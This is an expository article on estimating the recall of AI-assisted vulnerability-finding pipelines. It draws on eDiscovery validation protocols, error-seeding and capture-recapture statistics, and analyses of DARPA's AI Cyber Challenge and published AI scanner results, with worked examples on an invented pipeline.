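ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that reviewing an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that people accepted and rejected. In the invented pipeline, a team that sampled only the findings that verification rejected would count all 88 confirmed findings as real and miss the experts' 12 mistaken rejections. It would estimate the two filters' recall as 88 out of 114, or 77%, when the true figure is 70%.

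### The *Broiler Chicken* protocol

Gilbert's order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a price-fixing case against chicken producers, sets out a fuller method, which requires random samples from three groups of documents. Grossman, the court's special master in the case, later adapted the protocol with Cormack and added a fourth group.

| Group sampled | Gilbert's order | Grossman and Cormack's model protocol | Closest equivalent in the invented pipeline |
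|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the review | 500 | 400 | 88 confirmed findings |
| Rejected by human reviewers | 500 | 400 | 42 expert rejects |
| Excluded by software and never read | 2,000 | 1,600 | 870 verification rejects |
| Excluded by keywords | None | 1,600 | Code that screening never flagged |

If a party used no such software and people read every document, the order calls for 500 accepted documents and 2,500 rejected ones. Either way, an expert in the case reviews all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from or how anyone had coded it. The party then scales up the responsive documents in each sample and calculates:

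recall = found ÷ (found + wrongly rejected + never reviewed)

Each term is an estimated number of responsive documents. The first is usually smaller than the number of documents the party accepted, because the expert will disagree with some of those decisions. This avoids counting all 88 confirmed findings as real.

Under the order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but does not prove that the review was adequate. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents are important or merely repeat what the review had already found. A vulnerability team should similarly publish the severity of the real flaws among its rejects, since one critical login flaw could matter more than several minor ones. It shouldn't adopt the 70% target, which Grossman and Cormack base on how often lawyers agree about relevance.

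Not all lawyers accept the protocol as a model. In *“Transparency,” “Discovery-on-Discovery” Type Disclosures, and Party-Opponent Validation in eDiscovery*, Weiner and Backhouse (2019) object that the parties negotiated it for one unusually large case, and that neither the rules nor good practice requires it. They argue that a party should have to disclose its search methods only after someone identifies a specific deficiency.

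This argument is mainly about what one side can force the other to reveal, so it does not cast doubt on the statistics. It would also be a bad rule for vulnerability counts, because readers cannot identify a deficiency in rejects they have never seen. A team can publish the sample sizes and results without releasing details of unpatched flaws.

### Measuring one stage or the whole process

The *Broiler Chicken* samples cover only the documents left after keyword searches and other early cuts. The order assumes those cuts were adequate, so its recall figure does not account for relevant documents they removed.

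The parties in a later case about chemical prices disputed whether that is acceptable. The defendants planned to use keywords and then machine-learning software, but to measure recall only for the software. Francis, the court's special master, found this unreasonable because it ignored the documents that the keywords had eliminated (Francis, 2022, *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation*). The defendants then agreed to test both stages together. Francis also rejected the plaintiffs' proposal, partly because it would have counted errors by human reviewers, which the law did not require.

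According to The Sedona Conference, the defendants' recall ranged from 74% to 89%. Francis accepted these figures but acknowledged that the plaintiffs' method might have produced lower ones. For example, if the human reviewers had kept 80% of the responsive documents they read, recall for the whole process would have been 59% to 71%.

Courts still do not always require the broader measurement. EDRM's *A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied* (2026) reports an August 2026 ruling in a case where both sides had agreed to test the null set. The plaintiffs also wanted to test the documents coded as responsive and those excluded before the review began, but the court denied that request.

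These rulings concern how much effort a party owes its opponent, so they set no standard for what counts as end-to-end recall. In the invented pipeline, the reject samples give a recall of about 69% for verification and expert review combined. The team should label that figure as the recall of those two stages, because the whole pipeline's recall is only 42%.

For most reviews, Ahmadia and colleagues recommend the simpler design of drawing one random sample from the whole collection. A sample of 200 from the pipeline's 1,000 candidates would contain about 174 that were rejected at verification, 8 that the experts rejected and 18 confirmed findings. It could give a rough overall figure for the filters, but 8 cases are too few to show much about expert review. Separate samples from each stage are better for a team that wants to know which stage to fix.

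### The flaws that screening never flagged

A sample of the rejects cannot include the 80 real vulnerabilities that screening missed. To estimate how many were missed, the team must also sample the code that screening did not flag, just as Grossman and Cormack sample the documents that keywords excluded.

Documents come in ready-made units, but the team has to divide code into units such as functions. Some flaws involve several functions, so the team also needs a rule for assigning each flaw to one function, such as the one a patch would have to change. Reviewers need to be able to read the surrounding code, because a function can look harmless until they see how the rest of the program uses it.

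Suppose the 80 flaws are in 80 different functions among 20,000 that screening never flagged, a rate of 0.4%. Auditing a sample of 200 functions would take 400 hours at two hours each, with a 45% chance of finding no flaws. Finding none would still be consistent with as many as about 300 flaws among the 20,000. To find 10 on average, the team would have to audit 2,500 functions, which would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one expert's time. If it found exactly 10, the estimate would be 80 flaws, with an interval of roughly 38 to 147.

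Sampling more heavily from risky code would help. A team could group code by risk, using a file ranking like the one Carlini and colleagues used. If the riskiest 2,000 functions held 60 of the 80 flaws, about 1,400 audits, split optimally between those functions and the rest, would give the same standard error. That is still a large project, and the auditors will probably overlook some of the subtle flaws that screening missed.

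For very rare items, Grossman and Cormack recommend adding targeted searches of the discarded material. For instance, a security team could search unflagged code for missing permission checks. This can reveal, with little effort, a type of flaw that screening handles badly, but the team cannot extrapolate from the results to all the unflagged code because it did not choose the code at random.

Cost can also justify leaving some material unsearched. In the *Biomet* litigation, described by The Sedona Conference, keywords had cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million. The court declined to order a new search of the full collection, noting that it would cost "a million, or millions, of dollars" to test whether a new search would find many more relevant documents. The court had concluded that the first search missed a "comparatively modest number", although Grossman and Cormack put the keywords'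 estimated recall at only about 60%. A sample costs far less than a new search and can show whether one would be worthwhile, though it cannot recover everything a filter discarded.

Evaluators of AI models have an easier task because each unflagged conversation is already a separate unit and may take only minutes to read. They can sample these conversations directly, as in the Begg–Greenes example, but rare failures are still hard to measure. If one unflagged conversation in 10,000 contains a failure, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of finding none. The rule of three would then give an upper bound 30 times the true failure rate.

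## Planting known vulnerabilities to test the whole pipeline

Auditing code that screening never flagged takes thousands of hours because flaws in it are rare. A team can avoid that search by planting its own flaws, since it knows where they are. If it plants 50 and the pipeline reports 21 of them, recall on the planted flaws is 42%. That figure covers every stage, including screening. The main difficulty is that real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

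### The procedure

1. Choose flaw types in roughly the proportions the team expects among real flaws, by kind of mistake, programming language and part of the program. The project's past vulnerabilities are a reasonable guide.
2. Insert the flaws into a private copy of the code that nobody will release. Write a test that triggers each one, and check that the program still builds and passes its ordinary tests.
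3. Give the list to one person and hide it from everyone who runs the pipeline or judges its findings. Remove odd names, comments and entries in the change history that could give a flaw away.
4. Run every stage unchanged, with the usual models, budgets and reviewers.
5. Record which stage lost each planted flaw. Remove the planted flaws from the published count and from anything sent to maintainers.

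Hiding planted flaws from an AI system takes more care than hiding them from people. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes MDASH, a multi-model scanner that starts by analyzing a project's past changes. A flaw planted in the most recent change could stand out to such a system. If a model's training data included the public version of a well-known program, the model could also detect the altered line.

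Suppose the team running the invented pipeline plants 50 flaws, and the pipeline treats them exactly as it treats the 200 real ones.

| Stage | Planted flaws reaching the stage | Passed on | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Verification | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Expert review | 24 | 21 | 3 |

The stage recalls are again 60%, 80% and 87.5%, but the team can now observe them. These estimates are imprecise. With 21 of 50 planted flaws found, the exact 95% interval for end-to-end recall is 28% to 57%. Narrowing it to about five points either way would take roughly 375 planted flaws. The experts' recall is based on only 24 flaws, so its interval is 68% to 97%. To measure that stage with less effort, the team could add more planted flaws directly to the experts' queue, with reports written in the same style as the others.

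### Mills's estimator

Programmers had this idea long before AI could search for flaws. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits it to internal memoranda by H. D. Mills. It adapts a method for estimating the size of animal populations, and its formula is:

estimated natural flaws = natural flaws found × planted flaws ÷ planted flaws found

The invented pipeline found 42% of the planted flaws, so the 84 real flaws it found should be about 42% of the real total. The formula gives 84 × 50 ÷ 21, or 200. A team that didn't know 4 of its 88 confirmed findings were false would enter 88 and get about 210, so it should first correct the count for precision. If the 84 is treated as fixed, the uncertainty in the planted recall gives a range of about 148 to 298 for the real total.

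The estimate can change a lot when the tester finds one more or one fewer planted flaw. In an example from the 1977 report, a program has 80 natural errors and 20 planted ones, and a tester finds 25 in all. If 5 of the 25 are planted, the formula gives the correct answer of 80. It gives 63 if 6 are planted and 105 if 4 are planted.

Planting more flaws would reduce that problem but would not correct for a difference in difficulty. Mills's formula assumes that planted and natural flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose the pipeline finds 35 of the 50 planted flaws because they are simpler than the natural ones. The estimate becomes 84 × 50 ÷ 35, or 120, which is 80 below the true total. In general, the estimate equals the true total multiplied by the ratio of natural recall to planted recall.

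An older study, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, tested whether planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones. The researchers took 17 Pascal programs that different people had written to do the same job, and made 408 versions with one planted error each. Planted and natural errors both varied widely in how long they took to cause a failure, and the researchers concluded that the two groups were about equally hard to find overall. But errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, and some planted errors accidentally corrected natural ones.

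The 1977 report suggests sorting errors by difficulty, which helps only if the team can tell how difficult each error is to find. Sorting by type of flaw is easier, though the Pascal results show that much of the variation remains. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) calls the assumptions behind the formula "troubling" but says its estimate is still better than a guess. That seems right as long as the team publishes the share of planted vulnerabilities the pipeline found beside the estimated total, so that readers can see how much the total depends on that share.

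### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The US defense research agency DARPA ran a much larger planting exercise from 2023 to 2025 with the health research agency ARPA-H. Forty-two teams competed to build systems that find and fix vulnerabilities without human help, and seven reached the final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the final using the organizers' database, the teams' code and discussions with all seven teams.

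The final lasted about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organizers issued 53 challenges based on real open-source programs in C and Java, and scored 48 of them. In 16 of the scored challenges, a flaw could be anywhere in the program. In the other 32, the systems had to examine a particular change to the code.

The scored challenges contained 63 known flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organizers wrote most of them by hand, modeled on past vulnerabilities, so that the AI systems could not have seen them in training. A few were real flaws found while the organizers were preparing the challenges. Eight of the code changes contained no planted flaw and served only as places to look for real ones.

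To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. It delivered the input through a harness, a small program that feeds data to one part of the software. A proof was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Wrong submissions reduced a team's score, though only slightly at first. A team with 50% accuracy on a challenge lost 6% of its points for that challenge.

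The organizers also planted false alarms. They asked the systems to judge 13 reports from conventional code scanners, 5 of which were wrong. The most accurate system judged 10 of the 13 correctly. A team could use the same method to measure how often its verifier or experts accept a false finding.

### Reconciling the results

Between them, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. The percentages depend on which announcement a reader consults.

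| Source | Planted flaws | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides from the award ceremony | 70 | 54 (77%) | 43 (61%) |
| DARPA's corrected announcement | 63 | 54 (86%) | 43 (68%) |

The first row comes from Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. The second comes from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). According to an editor's note in the DARPA article, the competition's administrator reviewed the total and reduced it to 63. The note does not identify the other seven flaws.

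The seven missing flaws were probably in the five unscored challenges. Carney's slides cover 28 repositories and 53 challenges, whereas Zhang and colleagues count 63 flaws in 24 repositories and 48 challenges. They left out the five challenges that had no harness, and four of those used repositories that appear nowhere else in the final, which accounts for the whole difference in repositories and challenges. If this is right, 63 is the fair denominator for comparing teams, because nobody could score on the other seven. A company measuring its own pipeline should be slower to drop such flaws, because a real vulnerability that the pipeline cannot demonstrate is still a miss.

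The teams patched 68% of all 63 flaws, but DARPA also incorrectly describes that figure as the share of identified flaws that were patched. The teams patched 80% of the 54 flaws they found.

The number of real flaws found in the final also changed. DARPA announced 18, 6 in C programs and 12 in Java. Zhang and colleagues count 25 across ten projects, 12 of them patched. They do not explain the increase, but disclosure to maintainers was continuing when they wrote, so later checking may have added some.

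With these numbers, Mills's formula gives 25 × 63 ÷ 54, or about 29 real flaws in total. That would leave only 4 undiscovered in 54 million lines of code, which is hard to believe. The maintainers of curl, one of the programs in the final, accepted six vulnerabilities from two AI scans in 2026. Some of those may have been outside the competition's scope, since the systems could prove only flaws that a harness could trigger. Even so, the most likely explanation is that the planted flaws were much easier to find than the real ones.

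### Where the systems lost planted flaws

Some losses had little to do with an AI model's ability to recognize a flaw. One planted flaw, in the Linux system software systemd, caused a crash only on the second run. The organizers ran each submitted input 100 times by default, but some teams' systems ran theirs once, detected no crash and discarded a valid proof. In a pipeline's published counts for each stage, that loss would look like a correctly rejected false alarm.

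Another flaw was an integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d. AddressSanitizer, the usual detector for memory errors, does not catch integer overflows, so a system needed a different detector, UBSan. Several teams had included UBSan, but only Trail of Bits' system handled the flaw correctly.

Merging duplicates caused further losses. The organizers had planted five buffer overflows in one function of the networking program shadowsocks-libev, and the five crashes differed only by line number. Systems that grouped crashes by function treated them as a single flaw. That is correct under the counting rule set out earlier, which counts a mistake repeated within one component once. Some systems recognized the pattern and fixed all five together. A team that planted five such flaws but counted its findings by root cause would therefore report four misses even if its pipeline had found all five.

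The 47 harnesses for the network analyzer Wireshark took up about 20.9 gigabytes each, or roughly a terabyte in all, which could fill a system's disk or exhaust its memory before it began searching for flaws. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but stopped scoring at around the time this challenge arrived, and Zhang and colleagues consider it the most likely cause. The two teams' pipelines in effect missed every later flaw, however easy it was to find.

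Planted flaws also interfered with one another. One harness for the PDF library PDFBox contained four flaws that made the program hang and two that used up its memory. The hangs looked nearly identical, so systems merged them as duplicates. Once a fuzzer found an easy hang, it kept triggering it and never reached the flaws behind it. A team can reduce this interference by spreading its planted flaws over several copies of the code. It should also take its published count from a copy without planted flaws, because a planted flaw could hide a natural one in the same way.

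Zhang and colleagues often could not tell whether a system had failed to recognize a flaw or had simply stopped working. The teams chose which activity logs to send, and the organizers had designed the logging for live scoring rather than later analysis. Planting flaws can't show where a pipeline loses them unless each stage saves its decisions.

### A simple baseline found more than half

Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the planted flaws were to find by running ordinary fuzzing, without a language model, on the harnesses that contained them. Each run used 16 processor cores for up to six hours per harness. Over three runs, fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws, or 54%.

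Unlike the competing systems, this baseline searched only harnesses known to contain a flaw and didn't have to manage dozens of challenges at once. Despite these advantages, its results show that many of the flaws were not a demanding test of AI. This was deliberate for Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks-libev, where the organizers wanted to test patching and the merging of duplicates.

The competing systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Since they found 54 in total, they must have found 32 of fuzzing's 34, and all seven missed the other two. Most of the 22 were in challenges that pointed the systems to a particular change in the code. Many required a carefully built input, such as a compressed file or text matching a complicated pattern. Random changes are unlikely to produce such an input, but a language model can work out from the source code what it must look like.

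Fuzzing found 75% of the planted C flaws but only 17% of the Java ones. The final contained 40 C flaws and 23 Java flaws, so overall recall was 54%. If those two counts had been swapped, the same success rates would have given 38%. The choice of flaws can change measured recall by 16 points without any change in the tool. A team should report recall separately for each language and type of flaw, so that readers can reweight it for their own code.

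### Why 86% is not the recall of any one system

A flaw counts towards the 54 if at least one of the seven systems found it, so the dav1d overflow is included even though six systems missed it. Zhang and colleagues report each team's number of distinct proofs and the share that the organizers accepted. Together, these figures give an upper limit on how many flaws each system found.

| Team | Accepted proofs | Highest possible share of the 63 planted flaws |
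|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 68% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 65% |
| Theori | 34 | 54% |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 44% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 44% |
| Shellphish | 28 | 44% |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 2% |

The best system found at most 68% of the planted vulnerabilities, and the median system found at most 44%. These figures are upper limits because some of the accepted proofs may be for real flaws rather than planted ones.

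Combined recall can be high even when every system is weak. If seven systems each independently found 25% of the flaws, together they would find 1 − 0.75⁷, or 87%. The 86% figure applies to an organization that will run all seven systems and keep everything they find, but it greatly overstates what an organization running only one of them would find.

All of these systems date from August 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the systems' recall is a poor guide to that of current tools. The single test run, the wrong detector and the full disk could still happen with current tools, because a stronger model would not necessarily prevent any of them.

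### How realistic planted flaws are

In *AIxCC curl details*, Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes flaws that the organizers added to his program. Three invented protocol handlers, including one for "totallyfineprotocl", had similar null-pointer bugs. Another flaw copied a web header of any length into a 64-byte buffer. Stenberg found the flaws fairly straightforward and expected many current tools to catch them, although he had seen only part of the code. He had heard that the organizers considered putting back flaws from old CVEs, and did not know why they hadn't done so for curl.

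Yet the fuzzing baseline and all seven systems failed on two of the six flaws planted in curl. To trigger them, an input had to pass through several steps of encoding or encryption, and the language models made mistakes in those steps. A flaw can therefore be easy to see in the code but hard to demonstrate. Tests with planted flaws like these may overstate recall for screening and understate it for a verifier that requires a working proof.

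Others were artificial in a way that could help an AI reviewer. Zhang and colleagues mention backdoors in curl, systemd and a Java compression library that contained the word "flag", as in hacking contests, a label that real vulnerabilities seldom have. A system could fix these backdoors by deleting them. *SWE-Test* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI bug-finding, argues more generally that synthetic bugs rarely match the constraints of real ones or spread across as many functions. *OpenAnt* (2026) cites research in which detection accuracy averaged 10.5% higher on synthetic test sets than on real-world ones.

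### Testing on historical flaws

A team can avoid artificial flaws by running its pipeline on an old version of a program that contained vulnerabilities found later. Fixing these flaws has usually made their location and cause clear. But an AI model may have read about them. *SWE-Test* cites an estimate that one leading model's results on an older set of hacking exercises involved leaked solutions about 14% of the time. Using flaws disclosed after the model's training ended reduces this risk, provided the system cannot look up the answer online.

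Selection bias is harder to fix, because a list of historical flaws contains only those that somebody found. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws and 100 hard ones, and earlier researchers found 70 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones. A new pipeline finds 80% of easy flaws and 20% of hard ones, whether or not anyone has found them before.

| Flaws | Easy | Hard | Found by the pipeline | Recall |
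|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | 70 | 10 | 58 | 72.5% |
| Still unknown | 30 | 90 | 42 | 35% |
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The pipeline's recall is 72.5% on the historical list but less than half that on the flaws nobody has found, which matter most to a defender. The historical list could instead understate recall on undiscovered flaws if earlier researchers used methods that suit some types of flaw and the new pipeline is better at others.

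Planted flaws do not have this selection problem, but they are limited to what their writers thought of. A team can use both planted and historical flaws and report the results separately. If the pipeline finds 90% of planted flaws and 60% of historical ones, the gap suggests that applying Mills's formula to the planted result alone could give a misleading estimate.

### Published recall figures

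AI developers have published several high recall figures since 2025. They cover different parts of the work, and none of the descriptions includes a decision by human experts.

| System and test | Flaws found | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Aardvark on "golden" repositories | 92%, number not given | Identification of known and planted flaws; stages not specified |
| MDASH on a private driver | 21 of 21 planted | The automated system in its default configuration |
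| MDASH on the Windows component clfs.sys | 96% of 28 historical | Rediscovery by the automated system, with help from a custom proof tool |
| MDASH on the Windows component tcpip.sys | 7 of 7 historical | Rediscovery by the automated system |
| Antiproof on BountyBench | 44 of 46 historical | Generating vulnerability reports for a given project |
| MDASH on CyberGym | 96.5% of 1,507 historical | Finding, validating and proving a flaw after reading a description of it |

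The first figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*. Aardvark scans code, tries to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated environment, and passes its proposed patches to people for review. OpenAI does not say whether the 92% counts flaws before or after the attempt to trigger them, or how many of the flaws were planted. It also does not give the total number of flaws, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval. If Aardvark found 23 of 25 flaws, for example, the true recall could plausibly be as low as 74%.

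Aardvark became Codex Security in March 2026. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that false positive rates fell by more than half during testing. Rerunning the updated tool on the "golden" repositories would show whether recall also fell.

Microsoft ran its cleanest test of MDASH on a sample driver that it uses to interview security researchers. The company has never published the driver, so it is unlikely to be in the models' training data. MDASH found all 21 planted flaws with no false positives. With so few flaws, its true recall could still be as low as 87% (one-sided 95% confidence limit). Flaws written for a job interview may also be easier to find than those in a mature product.

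The two Windows components are a more realistic test but a less independent one. Microsoft built MDASH's more than 100 specialized agents by studying past CVEs and their patches, and does not say whether these included the 35 cases used in the test. It also wrote a tool to prove flaws in clfs.sys. By the same one-sided limit, recall could be as low as 84% for clfs.sys and 65% for tcpip.sys. Microsoft warns that the results do not predict what share of future flaws MDASH will find.

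*Antiproof* (2026) describes a system that writes its own vulnerability detectors and measures recall on flaws that outsiders had reported to bug bounty programs. The system generated reports for 44 of the 46 flaws, but this score does not show how many of those reports would pass expert review. Flaws that earned a bounty are also a selected group, since an outsider found each one and convinced the company that it mattered.

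### What MDASH's 52 failures show

The CyberGym result has the largest sample and the most detailed account of losses. It is also the furthest from a real search, because the benchmark gives the system a description of each flaw, which it would not have in ordinary use. Of the failures in which an earlier version of MDASH searched the wrong part of the code, 82% came from tasks with vague descriptions that named no file or function.

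Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* traces each of the later version's 52 failures to a stage. Subtracting the losses in order gives the stage recalls.

| Stage | Flaws reaching the stage | Lost | Stage recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 1,507 | 8 | 99.5% |
| Validate | 1,499 | 10 | 99.3% |
| Prove | 1,489 | 34 | 97.7% |

About two-thirds of the losses came from the requirement for a working proof. Some programs accept only files in elaborate formats that the system could not construct, and some took too long to build. Microsoft reports that proof is also the main bottleneck in real searches.

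The validation failures show how one stage's wording can cause the next stage to reject a real flaw. In one case, the scan correctly found that the program used memory after releasing it, but described the danger as a "risk if any destructor or cleanup code attempts to free" the memory. The validator found no definite path to the error and rejected the finding. A newer model named the line that released the memory, which gave the validator something concrete to check.

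The 96.5% figure counts any crash as a success, even one caused by a flaw other than the intended one. This avoids a problem *SWE-Test* identifies in CyberGym's usual scoring, which gives no credit for finding a different real bug. But it makes 96.5% an upper limit on recall for the 1,507 known flaws, and recall is lower if any success came from a different flaw.

Microsoft then tried newer models on the 52 failures, and they solved between 19 and 23. From this the company projects an overall score of 97.8% to 98.1%, assuming the newer models would still solve everything the old ones had. Retesting only the failures can never lower a score, and the original models might also have solved some of them on a second attempt. A fair comparison would run both sets of models again on all 1,507 tasks.

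## Using separate searches and later discoveries to estimate what nobody found

Planted and historical flaws show how a pipeline handles vulnerabilities that somebody already knows about. A team can estimate how many are still unknown by searching the same code twice and comparing the results. The less the two sets of findings overlap, the more flaws probably remain.

### The Lincoln–Petersen estimate

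Suppose search A finds 60 real flaws, and search B, run without access to A's results, finds 50. They have 30 in common, so together they find 80.

B found 30 of A's 60 flaws, or half. If B is equally good at finding the flaws that A missed, its 50 findings are half of all the flaws in the code. The total is then 100, and about 20 remain unseen. As a formula:

estimated total = found by A × found by B ÷ found by both

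Biologists use this Lincoln–Petersen estimate to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then check how many animals in a second catch have marks. Mills's formula is the same estimate, with planted flaws as the marked animals. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports that in 1973 Basin treated one tester's findings as the marked group instead of planting flaws.

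The formula breaks down when two searches have nothing in common, because it then divides by zero. Chapman's correction avoids this:

estimated total = (found by A + 1) × (found by B + 1) ÷ (found by both + 1) − 1

It gives an estimate of 99 for the example, with a 95% interval of roughly 84 to 115. But the estimate is unreliable when the two searches share very few flaws. If A had found 10 flaws and B had found 8, the estimate would be 98 with no shared flaws and about 49 with one.

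Mistakes in the lists can also inflate the estimate. If the team failed to match 5 of the 30 shared flaws, the estimate would rise from 100 to 120. If it matched all 30 but each list also contained 10 false findings, none of them shared, the estimate would be 140. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) points out that ecologists know the matching problem well because they sometimes misidentify animals. A team should therefore remove false findings and match the rest by root cause before calculating the estimate.

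### Easy and hard flaws

The estimate assumes that B finds A's flaws no more often than it finds other flaws. That is usually wrong, because A's flaws are mostly the easy ones. Suppose the code has 80 easy flaws, which any search has a 70% chance of finding, and 120 hard ones, which it has a 5% chance of finding. Two completely independent searches would produce these results on average:

| | Easy | Hard | All |
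|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaws | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Found by each search | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| Found by both | 39.2 | 0.3 | 39.5 |
| Found by at least one | 72.8 | 11.7 | 84.5 |

The formula gives an estimate of 62 × 62 ÷ 39.5, or about 97 flaws, but there are 200. The estimate implies that both searches missed about 13 flaws, when they actually missed about 115. It is too low because 56 of the 62 flaws A found were easy to find, so B found 64% of A's flaws but only 31% of all flaws.

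As with the stages of a pipeline, differences in difficulty are enough to make independent searches overlap. If both searches have the same chance *p* of finding a particular flaw, the estimate is approximately:

true total × (average of *p*)² ÷ (average of *p*²)

Here the estimate is 200 × 0.31² ÷ 0.1975, or about 97. The average of *p*² is never smaller than the square of the average, so uneven difficulty can only lower the estimate.

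In theory, the team could sort the flaws by difficulty and estimate each group separately. But each search finds only about 6 hard flaws, and there is a 74% chance that the two searches share none of them. If so, Chapman's formula would give an estimate of 48 hard flaws instead of the actual 120.

The formula can also overestimate the total if the searches have opposite strengths. Suppose the code has 100 memory errors and 100 logic flaws. A finds 70% of the memory errors and 5% of the logic flaws, and B does the reverse. Each finds 75 flaws, but they share only about 7, so the formula gives a total of about 800 when the true total is 200. An overlap estimate is therefore a reasonable lower bound only when the searches tend to find the same kinds of flaw.

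### Chao's estimator for several searches

With more than two searches, a team can use an estimator developed by the statistician Anne Chao. It needs the number of flaws that exactly one search found (*f*₁) and the number that exactly two found (*f*₂). For *t* searches:

estimated unseen flaws = (*t* − 1)/*t* × *f*₁² ÷ (2 × *f*₂)

If many flaws turned up once and few turned up twice, the searches are still finding rare flaws, and there are probably many more. For two searches that find equal numbers of flaws, the result is the same as Lincoln–Petersen. Applying Chao's formula to the average counts for the 80 easy and 120 hard flaws gives:

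| Independent searches | Flaws found | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 97 | 200 |
| 5 | 107 | 129 | 200 |
| 10 | 128 | 199 | 200 |
| 20 | 157 | 200 | 200 |

After ten searches, almost every flaw found only once or twice is hard to find, so the easy flaws no longer distort the estimate. The estimate is this accurate only because all the hard flaws are equally hard to find. If this kind of search could never find 60 of them, the estimate would settle at about 140, however many searches the team ran. Chao's estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum. A team can recalculate it after each search, and if it is still rising, the true total is probably higher.

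### When the searches share a model or a filter

AI searches are rarely as independent as the ones in these examples. Suppose the code has 100 flaws and A and B again find 60 and 50, but they use the same model and have 40 in common instead of 30. The formula then gives an estimated total of 75. A and B have already found 70 different flaws between them, so the estimate leaves only 5 to find when there are actually 30.

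The effect was at least this large in Song's experiment with 150 planted errors. The overlap between two reviews by the same model gives an estimated total of at most 71, less than half the true number. Reviews by two different models give at most 99 to 108, which is still too low. These estimates are rough because they combine separate averages.

The Open Source Security Foundation's *CRSBench Results* describes a larger test, comparing ordinary fuzzing with an AI agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, on 304 known flaws, with three runs of each. Fuzzing found 80 flaws and the agent found 244. Both totals include 74 flaws that both methods found. Neither method found the remaining 54.

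| Searches compared | Flaws found | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fuzzing runs | 80 | 80 | 304 |
| Three runs of the agent | 244 | 247 | 304 |
| Fuzzing and the agent | 250 | 264 | 304 |

The first two estimates assume that all flaws are equally easy to find and that all runs are equally effective. They are approximate, partly because the published number of runs corresponds to 307 flaws. The fuzzing runs mostly found the same flaws. A single run found 24.6% of all flaws on average, and all three together found only 26.3%. Someone with only those runs would have concluded that the search was complete when almost three-quarters of the flaws were still unfound. Comparing two very different methods gave the best estimate, but it was still only 14 unseen flaws when there were 54.

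The DARPA final gives a similar result. The seven teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, the later fuzzing baseline found 34, and both found 32. The formula gives an estimated total of 57 flaws. The teams and the baseline had found 56 between them, so the estimate implies about one unseen flaw, but there were actually seven. The two searches were not independent, because nearly all the teams' systems included the same kind of parallel fuzzing, according to Zhang and colleagues. The teams found 94% of the flaws that the baseline found, compared with 76% of those it missed.

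The teams' individual totals cannot replace this comparison, because an overlap estimate depends on which flaws each team found. The totals also mix planted and real flaws. FuzzingBrain's *Our Key Achievements* lists 28 vulnerabilities, six of them real and previously unknown. That leaves 22 of the 63 planted flaws, or 35%, compared with the upper limit of 44% calculated earlier for that team.

If both searches use the same verifier, the estimate leaves out any flaws that the verifier cannot confirm, even when the searches are independent. Suppose the code has 200 flaws, but the verifier requires a working proof and only 100 of the flaws allow one. Each search gets 60 of those 100 past the verifier, with 36 in common, and the formula gives 100. That is correct for the flaws that can pass the verifier, but it omits the other 100, which could never appear on either list.

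To include flaws that verification filters out, the team would have to compare the searches' candidates before verification and have experts judge them without requiring a proof. That takes more work, but a small random sample of candidates from each search would show whether the filter is removing many flaws that the searches have in common.

### How accurate the estimates were for software inspections

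Software engineers have used overlap estimates since the early 1990s to decide whether a document needs another inspection. Each inspector reads the document alone, so their lists of defects are the results of separate searches.

Eick and colleagues (1992) applied the method to 13 inspections of software requirements and designs. Most inspections found 20 to 50 defects. Nobody knew the true totals, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors' impressions agreed with the estimates. This is weak evidence because inspectors cannot see what they all missed, though their intuition may be better than that suggests. Briand and colleagues cite a later study in which inspectors' own estimates of how much they had found had a median error of zero.

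Briand and colleagues tested the estimators against known totals. Software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected eight requirements documents (four documents, each in two versions), with six to eight people inspecting each one. Each document contained 15 to 29 known defects, which were real mistakes from its development that the experimenters had put back. For each document, the researchers compared the estimate from every possible team of two to six inspectors with the true number of defects.

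Most of the estimates were too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator met the researchers' standard of a median error within 20% and no extreme results. The best choice for three inspectors, the jackknife, had a median error of −27%, so a document with 29 defects would typically get an estimate of about 21. Chao's estimators were closer on average but occasionally far too high. The worst estimate from a team of three was 15 times the true number.

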